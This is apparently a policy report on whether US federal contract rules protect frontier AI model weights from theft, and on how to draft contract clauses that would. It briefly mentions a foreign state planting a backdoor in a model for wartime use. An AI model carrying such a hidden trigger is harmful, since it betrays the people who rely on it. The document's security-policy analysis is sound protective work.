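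A proposed rule on CUI from June 2026 would extend similar duties to contractors across the government. It is one of four that the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the FAR, issued on 23 June as part of a wider rewrite, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. The agency would list the CUI in a contract on a standard form, and the contractor would protect what the form lists. The National Law Review reports that the duties would cover commercial contracts, except those for off-the-shelf items, and would require Revision 3 of SP 800-171. Agencies could also demand an outside assessment.

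An official worried about weight theft could not simply write "model weights" on the form, because the form records CUI and the regulation excludes a company's own information. The proposal would therefore improve how contractors protect CUI but would not protect commercial weights.

### Cloud services and the weights inside them

Agencies usually reach an AI model through a cloud service, which needs a security authorisation. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets many agencies rely on one review of a service. The provider draws a boundary around the systems that handle federal information and applies SP 800-53 controls inside it, with 156 at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. An independent assessor tests the controls, and the provider reports on them regularly afterwards.

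FedRAMP's access control, logging and monitoring requirements protect the copy of a developer's weights on inference servers inside the FedRAMP boundary. But the required security level depends on how much harm a breach of the government's information would do. An agency that used a chatbot only to summarise public documents could reasonably choose the Low level, even if the model had cost $200 million to train.

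The Defense Department adds its own impact levels for cloud services. Level 2 is for public and other less sensitive information, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information (CUI), Level 5 for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 for information classified up to Secret. At Level 5, government workloads generally can't share hardware with customers outside the federal government. Level 6 services run on a separate classified network, and their administrators need clearances.

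Under these levels, a developer can supply the same model at Level 6 and to the public. Cleared staff may then guard one copy of the weights in a closed building while identical copies sit in dozens of commercial data centres, so a thief who wants the model has no reason to attack the classified copy.

### Rules about who owns the contractor

A Defense Department proposal from May 2026 would require companies to disclose foreign ownership, control or influence before the award of any contract or subcontract above $5 million, even for unclassified work. Companies would then have three business days to report changes that might put them under foreign influence. The National Law Review lists access to intellectual property and critical technologies among the risks the department wants to reduce.

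That purpose is closer to protecting model weights than the purposes of the information rules are. A foreign investor with a board seat might press for access to a model, and the department could make the company block that access. But the proposal does not address hackers, bribed engineers or data leaving a cluster. It also generally exempts commercial products and services, which account for most sales of AI models, unless a senior official requires disclosure for a contract with sensitive data, systems or processes.

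The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through. GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) lets contracting officers remove products, refuse extensions or terminate contracts when the officers can't reduce the risk from foreign ownership, cybersecurity problems or geopolitical threats. An officer might use these strong remedies against a developer with notoriously poor security, but these general powers don't specify what security measures a developer should build.

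| Rule | Status | What it protects | Whose systems it covers | Does it reach the developer's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.204-21 | In force, while the FAR Council rewrites the FAR | Federal contract information | Contractor systems that hold it | Only copies on the same systems |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 with SP 800-171 | In force, with a move to Revision 3 planned | Covered defense information | Contractor systems that hold it, and cloud services used for it | Copies on the same systems, and possibly models made for the department |
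| Government-wide CUI rule | Proposed in June 2026 | CUI that the agency lists | Contractor systems that hold it | Same as above, for any agency |
| FedRAMP | In force | Federal information in cloud services | The provider's systems inside the boundary | Copies that serve agencies |
| Defense Department impact levels | In force | Defense information in cloud services | Authorised cloud services | Copies that serve the department, with stronger protection at Levels 5 and 6 |
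| Foreign ownership rule | Proposed in May 2026 | Defense information and technology, against foreign owners | None; it examines the company | Indirectly, and rarely for commercial sales |

The clause numbers are also changing. The Department of Defense has been replacing parts of the DFARS through temporary orders since December 2025, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, so anyone drafting a contract should check which text currently applies.

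### GSA's clause for language models

GSA has also written a contract clause specifically for AI models, 552.239-7001. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* gives as background the government's public break with Anthropic soon before, over limits on military use of its models. The draft applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

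Despite its title, much of the draft concerned the government's freedom to use the models. It would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" purpose and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of their makers' policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It would also have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. Companies objected strongly to the draft's breadth.

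GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. It renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", correctly identifying data as the thing to protect. GSA dropped the ban on foreign components and added more protection for contractors' existing intellectual property. It also exempted trade secrets from the duty to hand over documentation (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But contractors still had to pass the clause down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no direct federal contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

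The flow-down was a problem for anyone building on open-weight models, because a contractor can download one without dealing with its developer, who has no reason to sign anything. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called these duties unworkable and asked for a phased start. BSA, which represents software companies, warned that the draft would limit agencies' access to leading AI products. Companies also objected to a term that gave the clause precedence over their standard commercial agreements.

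GSA issued the final text of its language model clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October as a class deviation. A formal rulemaking with another round of comments will follow. The clause now applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It drops out of the contract if the model is incidental to the product or the contractor uses it only in its back office. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, the clause still overrides companies' commercial terms. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported relief among some commenters but continuing worries about how the clause would work in practice.

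### Whether GSA's clause protects weights

The duties in the final text apply to "Government Data", which means what the government submits to a model and most of what the model produces in reply. The main ones, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, are that contractors may generally keep this data only on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services, must separate it from other customers' data and may not train on it without permission. Model weights are neither submitted by the government nor produced for it, so these duties don't cover them. Contractors keep ownership of their base models, but the clause doesn't require them to protect those models from theft.

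The clause mentions weights once, in its terms for ending a contract. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that when the contract ends, contractors must delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. This deletion removes a full and valuable copy of the model if the developer retrained all of it for the agency. If the developer added only a small file of adjustments to a shared model, it removes that file and leaves the base weights in place.

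Contractors must report an incident within 72 hours if it affects a language model used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If a thief copied the weights from a training cluster that had never held government data, the developer could argue that the theft did not put government data at risk and not report it.

An agency could argue that a thief with the weights can experiment on the model in private until they find a prompt that makes it leak documents, then use that prompt against the agency. That reading is plausible, but the wording of the rules doesn't settle the question, and even a ruling in the agency's favour would only require a report after the theft. Adding a sentence that makes any suspected theft of the model's weights reportable, wherever it happens, would remove the doubt.

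The flow-down has the same gap. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the tasks that trigger it: designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring a model that processes government data. According to Mondaq, a subcontractor takes on the duties only to the extent that it handles that data. The duties would cover the cloud company that hosts an agency's chatbot, but usually not a different company that rents out the cluster where the developer trained the model, even though a thief could steal the same model there.

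The remaining rules that might protect model weights concern foreign influence. Contractors must favour systems that are developed and run in the United States and protected from foreign government control. They must also disclose whether anyone modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements. These terms address a foreign state that openly instructs the supplier, so they would not require the supplier to disclose that a spy had copied the weights.

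### The June 2026 directives

Two presidential directives came closer to addressing the security of AI developers themselves. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, makes it US policy "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Theft of model weights fits that description well, but most of the order's instructions concern government networks, software flaws and early access to powerful models.

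The order directs the NSA's director to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access is subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements meant to protect the models while officials use them, but the order sets no matching requirement for the developers' own clusters.

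Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing models. This does not ban contract requirements, because an agency that buys only from developers with secure clusters leaves every other developer free to train and sell models without permission. But the provision suggests that the administration would resist a rule that applied to companies with no federal contract.

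The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment". Its definition of the technology to protect includes models, chips and cloud services. It therefore covers training clusters as well as chatbots, which makes it broader than the contract rules.

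Section 4(c) gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure leading AI technology. Developers can decline to join. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better data centre security. Help with vetting matters most, because private employers lack the government's sources.

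Section 5(e) set the same deadline for guidance on baseline AI security practices "for the national security enterprise" (the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role). The baseline therefore binds agencies first and would reach developers through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. If the baseline covers only systems that agencies use, it will leave the same gap as FedRAMP.

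Another part of NSPM-11 could make weights harder to protect. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. But a developer's best responses to a break-in include withdrawing decryption keys and shutting machines down remotely. Agencies might also want their own copies of the weights so that no supplier could cut them off, and each copy would be another target. A contract could reconcile the two aims by naming an official, reachable at any hour, who can approve an emergency shutdown.

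The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Waivers last at most a year. The policies include rigorous security measures for the AI systems that agencies adopt. A developer that repeatedly lost control of its model weights might conceivably have its contracts ended under this rule, although the memorandum makes agencies responsible for ensuring security.

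### How quickly buyers can change a contract

The government's campaign against "woke AI" shows how fast new contract terms can spread. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which required that language models bought by agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing policy, turned the order into a purchasing rule 141 days later, on 11 December, with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum gave agencies 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to update their policies.

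Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the supplier pays the cost of decommissioning the model. The order also directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose their weights. The order therefore treated weights as sensitive, but only as a reason for the government not to ask for them.

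GSA softened the terms within months. Its June 2026 draft contained detailed duties on neutrality, but according to Crowell & Moring it also capped suppliers' liability for decommissioning and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. The September text replaced the detailed duties with a promise of "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. GSA could weaken a weight-security clause in the same way if the clause stated only a broad goal. A fixed number, such as a maximum outbound rate, would be harder to weaken unnoticed.

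Security standards would also be harder to implement as quickly. A supplier can adjust a model's instructions in days and an agency can test the answers itself, while a shielded data hall takes months to build. The remedy covers only the cost of removing one product from one agency, which is trivial compared with the value of a stolen frontier model.

### The copies that no rule reaches

These rules generally apply wherever government information is held, with some exceptions. If a developer kept its model in one training enclave, at 100 commercial sites and at three sites for government customers, FedRAMP would apply only to the three government sites, about 3% of the locations. If each site independently had a 1% yearly chance of a serious break-in, the chance of at least one serious break-in in a year would be about 65%. Perfect security at the government sites would lower that only to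 about 64%.

Developers that rent their machines are a little better protected than this suggests. Several large cloud companies hold FedRAMP authorisations for their ordinary commercial regions, so the host's buildings and administrators there may already meet federal controls whoever the tenant is. The authorisation covers only the host's side, not how the developer handles its keys, which employees can copy a checkpoint or how much data its own software can send out.

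Some federal procurement rules apply whether or not a system handles government information. M-26-04 sets conditions on the model itself. Section 889 of the 2019 defense act goes further and bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, such as Huawei's, as a substantial part of any system. The ban applies even if the company uses the equipment only in work unrelated to the government. Section 889 is easier to comply with than a weight-security standard would be, because a company only has to remove the banned equipment. But it shows that a federal contract can set conditions on machines that never handle government data.

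## Writing a contract requirement that covers model weights

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 (the annual law that sets defense policy) requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI and a contract rule to enforce it. The section took effect on 18 December 2025 and covers the protection of model weights, among other things. The contract rule could apply to a developer's own systems.

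### What section 1513 requires

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, "covered" technology includes any AI system that the department acquires and every component involved in developing and deploying it, such as source code, weights, training methods and training data. That wording also covers the cluster where a developer trained the model. Most other contract rules don't cover that cluster because it never holds government information.

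The law is less clear about copies of the same model that serve other customers. A developer could argue that the department acquired only its own service, and that Congress wanted requirements "narrowly tailored". The department could reply that the weights are identical in every copy. The law also ties the level of security to the harm a theft would do, and that harm is the same wherever the theft happens. Both readings are defensible, so the contract rule should settle the question explicitly. A model still in training also seems to fall outside the definition until the department buys it, even if it is the developer's most valuable asset.

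The duties apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host covered technology under a contract "or other agreement" with the department. They don't directly cover a cloud company that rents machines to the developer but has no agreement with the department. The words "other agreement" matter because the department buys some software through "other transactions", flexible agreements that are mostly exempt from the FAR and DFARS. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes them as a default route in the department's software buying process. Amending the DFARS alone could therefore miss some AI purchases, but the law also allows "other similar action".

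The law requires security to be proportionate to risk and to prioritize the most capable systems. The strictest tier must offer protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which handle classified information or support intelligence and military operations. The law doesn't define "similar" or set the number of tiers. A service open to the public can't copy the closed networks and security-cleared staff that protect many classified systems. But the law tells the department to tailor requirements to development, deployment, storage and hosting, so the department could require a closed network for training and unreleased models, and different measures for models that serve customers.

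The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. The department suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July. Extra requirements should suit all the department's software, with special components for highly capable AI. An overlay on SP 800-53 with a short annex would fit these instructions well.

The department must also weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development. The law doesn't explain how to measure either one, and the department's leaders have shown that they care more about speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the provision with a January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), that memo will likely influence how the department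 carries out the act's AI provisions. Officials will ask how much delay each control would cause, so a drafter who wants strict terms should estimate it.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the only fixed date was 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment, when the department had to update Congress on its progress. No public record appears to show whether it did. CMMC also began with a provision in a defense authorization act, the one for fiscal 2020, and its first requirements reached contracts almost six years later.

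Another provision, Section 6601, could supply some of the technical content. It requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by nation-states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The department could cite that guidance in contracts instead of writing its own.

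### What the pending bills would add

Congress is working on several further measures, but most of them ask for information or prototypes rather than better security at developers' sites.

| Proposal | Stage | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill for fiscal 2027, section 1634 | Committee draft, June 2026 | Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors |
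| Same bill, section 1655 | Committee draft, June 2026 | Prototypes of secure AI data centres |
| House defense bill, section 1502 | House draft, mid-2026 | A department-wide programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Jackson amendment to the House bill | Offered in June 2026 | Voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats |
| Houchin amendment to the House bill | Offered in June 2026 | A programme to build and test data centres that resist attacks by states |
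| S. 5601 | Introduced 29 September 2026 | Mandatory security reports from the largest AI contractors |

The Senate sections appear in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Jackson text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), includes an express provision that contractors don't have to adopt any measure the guidance recommends. The more practical Houchin text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have the department test ways to protect weights from theft, including on clusters that only run finished models, and estimate the cost of building such sites or retrofitting existing ones.

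S. 5601, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, resembles section 1634 in title and purpose. It would apply to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years, or use a model from a company that did, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). These companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights and recertify their information at least every 90 days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

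The department could use those reports to identify careless developers, but the reports wouldn't oblige them to improve. Banks has also asked the department to review the companies' defences. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that in his October letter he cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage and asked which assets the developers consider most sensitive. Unlike the bill and the letter, a contract requirement would have to specify what developers must do.

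### Which models the requirement covers

The first drafting decision is how to identify the models. Several methods already exist in law or in proposals, and each can misfire.

| Method | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list attached to the contract | Named models and versions | Goes out of date with the next release |
| A government test of capability | The NSA's classified test under Executive Order 14409 | Measures only hacking ability, and developers can't easily predict the result |
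| The developer's spending | The $1 billion threshold in S. 5601 | Selects companies, not models |
| The number of users | The 500-user threshold in section 1533 of the 2026 act, which covers assessment of the department's AI | Misses a powerful model that few people use |

Basumallik and colleagues criticise the user threshold because some of the department's most powerful systems may have few users. Letting the developer decide, as the SL5 draft does, would be worse. A sensible contract would use a government capability test and attach the resulting list, which the agency could update without renegotiating.

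The list also has to keep up with new versions. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) asks whether retraining or updating a model after award changes the scope of the contract or counts as ordinary maintenance. Either way, the security requirement should automatically cover a new version from its first checkpoint if the developer expects it to pass the threshold. A model should leave the list when openly downloadable models match it on the same test, because guarding it would then achieve little.

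### Which copies it covers

The definition of weights should include the forms a thief could use. Illustrative wording might be:

> "Covered weights" means the trained parameters of a covered model, in any form and at any site, whether or not the site handles government information. The term includes checkpoints, compressed copies and versions retrained for a customer.

The last phrase matters most because drafters tend to copy the structure of existing clauses, which protect systems that hold government data, and so end up protecting only the government's copy of the weights. That achieves little. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer keeps full copies of a model at eight sites, one of them for the government, and each site has an independent 2% chance of theft per year.

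| Requirement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 55.4% |
| Government's copy made perfectly safe | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Government's copy and the training cluster made perfectly safe | 11.4% | 45.5% |
| Four of the eight copies removed | 7.8% | 33.2% |
| Risk halved at all eight sites | 7.7% | 33.1% |

If eight sites each hold a copy of a model's weights, and each site has an independent 2% chance of theft per year, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 14.9% (1 − 0.98^8). Perfect security at the government site lowers this only to 13.2%, while halving the risk at every site lowers it to 7.7%. Deleting half the copies lowers it to 7.8%, so a contract should require the developer to justify each site as well as secure it.

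The sites probably wouldn't be equally risky. If one commercial site had a 10% yearly chance of theft, the yearly chance of a theft from at least one site would be 21.9%. Eliminating the risk to the government's copy would lower that to 20.3%, while reducing the weak site's risk to the same level as the others would lower it to 14.9%. A developer therefore needs an inventory of its copies before it can spend its security budget well.

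The main objection to covering every copy of the weights is that an agency would be regulating machines it doesn't use. Section 889, the ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment, is a precedent for doing so. The agency should also record in the contract file that it covers every copy because a thief could use a commercial one to work out attacks on the government's service. The contract could set minimum controls for every copy and add stricter rules for the training cluster and the government's own site.

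### The security level and the deadlines

A clause that demanded "SL4" would lead to a dispute, since Nevo and colleagues didn't write RAND's levels as a standard. "Appropriate security" is even harder to enforce. The contract should cite a specific version of a NIST baseline or overlay and include an annex listing the values an inspector will measure. If it cites "the latest version" of a document, any NIST update could put the developer in breach.

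Tiers also need to separate risks that really differ. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, points out that the Biden administration's AI purchasing rules set the same minimum practices for an AI-guided sorting arm on an assembly line and an AI-guided missile seeker. For weights, the tier should follow the model's capability, and the deadline should follow how long each measure takes to put in place. An illustrative schedule for existing sites is:

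| Deadline | Requirement | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| At award | Inventory of all copies, two-person approval for copying weights | Needs new procedures and modest software changes |
| 6 months after award | Developer-held keys, a separate management network, a first theft drill | Needs new software and network settings |
| 12 months after award | Outbound limit with an independent meter, and confidential computing for inference | Needs new equipment at some sites |
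| 36 months after award, strictest tier only | Shielded rooms, and stronger memory protection in newly bought accelerators | Needs construction and changes to chip designs |

A single deadline for all measures would either delay the easy ones for years or require chips that nobody sells. For the strictest tier, the contract should also set dates for intermediate steps, such as an approved building design at 12 months, so the agency doesn't discover in the third year that construction never began.

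### Binding cloud hosts and building owners

Flow-down clauses apply to subcontractors, but a developer's ordinary lease for a training cluster may not be a subcontract under its federal contract. The developer might have signed the lease years earlier for general business use. When an agency buys a model through a cloud company, the agency's contract is with the cloud company, and the developer is the cloud company's supplier. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight companies that signed AI agreements with the department in May.

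The requirement should therefore follow the weights rather than the chain of payments:

> The Contractor shall ensure that covered weights are kept only at sites whose operators have agreed in writing to the duties in Annex B, whether or not those operators are subcontractors under this contract.

Annex B could give each company only the duties it can carry out. A cloud company would restrict its administrators, support attestation and report break-ins across its network. A landlord that owns the building but never touches the servers would control the doors, guards, power and cooling. Both would have to admit the agency's assessors, because a developer can't grant access to a building it doesn't control. Existing leases may need a transition period of perhaps 12 months, after which the developer would have to change the lease or move the weights.

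### Proof of compliance

The department has already tried requiring more proof where the risk is higher. Schoemaker describes a 2019 audit that found nine contractors missing many required controls, including basic ones. The department then created three levels of confidence, with low for a self-assessment, medium for a government review of the supplier's security plan and an interview, and high for an on-site check. Under CMMC, it later cut the number of supplier systems that needed outside audits from 221,286 to 78,085 after companies complained. A weight-security clause would apply to far fewer systems, so on-site tests at every site with covered weights would be practical, at least for the strictest tier.

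An agency should ask bidders for the inventory of copies and a signed statement of which controls already work. After award, the developer should pass an exfiltration test at each site before its deadline. A new certification every 90 days, as in S. 5601, would then cover changes such as new sites or replaced equipment.

Agencies can easily mistake written policies for proof that controls work, so the annex should name the test for each control and the result that counts as a pass. Other agencies should be able to rely on the same results. Otherwise, a developer could face a different version of the same inspection for each federal customer.

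### Reporting thefts

S. 5601 would require reports within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident, such as weight theft, and within seven days for material vulnerabilities. Those limits are reasonable for an investigation after the fact but too slow to stop a theft in progress. A thief copying weights at 10 Mbit/s would have about 16% of a 2-terabyte model after 72 hours. At 160 Mbit/s, the rate of the hypothetical commercial service described earlier, the thief would have the whole model in 28 hours.

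The contract should require a phone call within a few hours of any suspicion that weights are leaving a site, followed by a written report within 72 hours. If the clause applied only to confirmed theft, the developer could spend weeks investigating before telling anyone. The host's deadline also needs to be shorter than the developer's, because if each had 72 hours, the agency might not hear for six days.

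Lists of reportable events usually miss something, so another Senate bill published on GovInfo adds a catch-all for incidents that the Secretary decides need timely notice. A contract could similarly require the developer to report any event the agency specifies in writing. It should not treat an honest early report as an admission of breach, because that would give the developer's lawyers a reason to delay reporting.

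### Waivers

Some site will eventually be unable to meet a requirement, so the contract needs a process for granting exceptions. The 2026 act bans AI from DeepSeek and other companies in adversary countries, but it lets the Secretary grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. A waiver for weight security could be narrower, covering one control at one site and stating the reason for the waiver and the temporary measure that replaces the control.

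Open-ended waivers are the main danger. Discussing the department's waivers for autonomous weapons, Basumallik and colleagues warn that a waiver with no end date can last for years without congressional scrutiny. They suggest notifying Congress when officials extend one. A weight-security waiver could expire after 180 days unless a more senior official approves a renewal. The agency could also use the number of active waivers to identify unrealistic controls. If eight of ten developers needed the same waiver, the agency should rewrite the control.

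The agency should also apply its duty to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI when it reviews requests for relief. A developer could submit measurements of the delay to its research, and the agency could compare them with the extra risk of granting relief. That would be fairer than weakening the rule for every developer because one of them expected delays.

### Remedies

The threat of termination is often not credible. The department has been bringing generative AI to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors, and an official would hesitate to cut off a model they use every day because one site failed a test. The contract therefore needs smaller penalties that the agency would use, such as withholding part of each payment until the site passes, barring new work at that site, or declining to extend the contract.

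Two ideas from the government's campaign against "woke AI" would suit weight security. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), OMB asked agencies to treat unbiased-AI terms as material to eligibility and payment and to support termination if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. Treating weight-security terms as material would strengthen a False Claims Act case. OMB also told agencies to add the unbiased-AI terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before extending performance. Doing the same with a weight-security clause would reach contracts signed before the clause existed.

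The Defense Department's October templates give suppliers 15 business days to answer a notice about a biased output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. That is normally 21 calendar days, and a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model through a 10 Mbit/s leak in less time. If an enclave has an open route out, the contract should require the developer to close it or remove the weights within a day. The longer period should apply only to faults that don't expose the model.

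The penalties should apply to failed controls, false statements and late reports. If a developer met every requirement and a state still stole the weights, the theft alone shouldn't count as a breach of contract. Punishing the developer wouldn't recover the weights, and it would give the next victim a reason not to report a theft.

### Hard cases

A reseller or software company often has no control over the model inside its product. Legal 500 explains that GSA's clause for language models still holds these contractors responsible, but lets them rely on attestations and existing assurance material from their subcontractors. Such attestations would be weak evidence of weight security, since the reseller can't check them. The developer should send its certificate directly to the government, and the reseller should only have to confirm that the certificate covers the model it sells. A reseller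 that runs the model on its own servers holds a copy of the weights, so it should meet the full requirements for that site.

The clause should exempt weights that a developer has already published, but still require the operator to check that its copy is unaltered. It should cover a version retrained on government data, because that version is a new secret. A rule against giving weights to "unauthorised persons" could accidentally stop a contractor from ever releasing a covered model openly. If the government wants that result, it should say so and defend it. Otherwise, the clause should allow publication after a documented company decision and advance notice to the agency.

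An office that buys 20 off-the-shelf chatbot subscriptions can't negotiate how the developer guards its training cluster, and most developers would decline such a small sale rather than change their systems. Contract terms for standard products are also politically unpopular. GSA narrowed its language model clause after industry criticism, according to Mondaq. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that section 803 of the House bill would limit certain federal and defence contract clauses for commercial products.

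If the government listed developers whose clusters have passed assessment, buyers could choose from the list, as they do with FedRAMP services, instead of negotiating over each small order. The threshold should count all of a developer's federal sales, including those through resellers. A threshold based on the value of each contract would be easier to evade, because a developer could receive many small orders that together exceeded it.

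If a developer refuses company-wide terms, an agency could buy from someone else, accept protection for its own copy only, or sign a temporary waiver while talks continue. If it accepts protection for its own copy only, the contract should state that commercial copies aren't covered, so that nobody later treats the purchase as evidence that the model is secure. The department has already shown that it will go without a supplier in a dispute over terms, having left Anthropic out of the May agreements after a disagreement over military use of the company's models. But an agency that excludes a developer can no longer set security terms for it by contract, and the developer can go on training and selling models under whatever security it chooses.

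### Eligibility, scoring or payment

The government can apply the same security requirements to a purchase in three ways. It can bar developers that don't meet them, give those that do a scoring advantage without excluding the rest, or pay for the security upgrade.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Can require protection for every copy | May leave few suppliers and lead to many waivers |
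| Scoring advantage | Rewards progress without excluding anyone | An insecure bidder can still win on price or quality |
| Payment | Can fund buildings and hardware that developers wouldn't buy for themselves | The government may pay for work the developer had already planned |

Eligibility rules suit measures that a developer can put in place quickly, but a company would have to build something slow, such as a shielded hall, before it knew whether it would win any work. For slow measures, the government could instead make the contract's later years conditional on passing the tests. A strict rule would also conflict with other policies. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* explains that the June presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directs defence and intelligence officials to adopt advanced models from multiple vendors faster, and the Senate bill has its own section on competition in AI procurement.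 If only one developer qualified, an official would have to waive the rule or accept a monopoly.

A scoring advantage avoids that problem, but its size matters. If an agency treated a secure bid as 10% cheaper than its actual price when comparing offers, the advantage on a $200 million contract would be worth $20 million. That would pay for better tests and key management but not for a $100 million data hall. Freshfields, a law firm, observes that contractors that invested early in the defence market's security requirements gained a competitive edge, and a scoring advantage is meant to have the same effect. The agency should give the advantage only for controls that assessors have tested. Otherwise, a bidder that exaggerates its security might win before anyone checks.

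The most direct way for an agency to get expensive security construction is to pay for it. A contract could price security separately and release the money in stages, for example after design approval, after construction and after the site passes an exfiltration test. To avoid paying for ordinary business costs, the agency could ask for the developer's existing security plan before negotiating and fund only the additions to it. The testing programmes in the House and Senate proposals would help by showing what such sites cost.

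For a first contract, combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. The inventory, two-person approval and incident reports could be conditions of eligibility, because they cost little and every developer can meet them. Verified outbound limits and confidential computing could earn points in the competition until their deadlines, then become mandatory. The government could pay part of the cost of shielded buildings and specialised hardware for the strictest tier, in exchange for the right to test them and share the resulting designs with other developers.

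## Whether federal contracts can change what developers do

Eligibility rules, scoring advantages and payments work only if developers want federal business enough to accept the terms. Supporters of using contracts assume that they do. They argue that developers spend too little on protection because a stolen model would hurt the public more than the company that lost it, and that the government can insist on more because it buys a great deal and cares about security. They also argue that securing a developer's systems for the government makes its other customers safer.

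### Testing the argument

There are good reasons to think developers underinvest in security. Nevo points out that if a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. If only one developer spent heavily on security, it would also fall behind its rivals. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so harm beyond that falls on other people and gives the company no extra reason to prevent it.

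Developers still have a lot to lose from a theft. Anthropic's share sale could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so a theft that cut that value by only 1% would cost shareholders $20 billion. But a theft that nobody detects or discloses doesn't move the share price, which weakens the threat. OpenAI's staff and board knew about the 2023 intrusion for more than a year before the public did.

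The federal government is a large buyer overall but a small customer for the AI industry. Schoemaker puts federal contracts at over $760 billion a year, of which AI accounted for $3.3 billion in 2022. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. Even if the department paid OpenAI the full $200 million in one year, that would equal about a day and a half of the company's revenue at that rate. Mint reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

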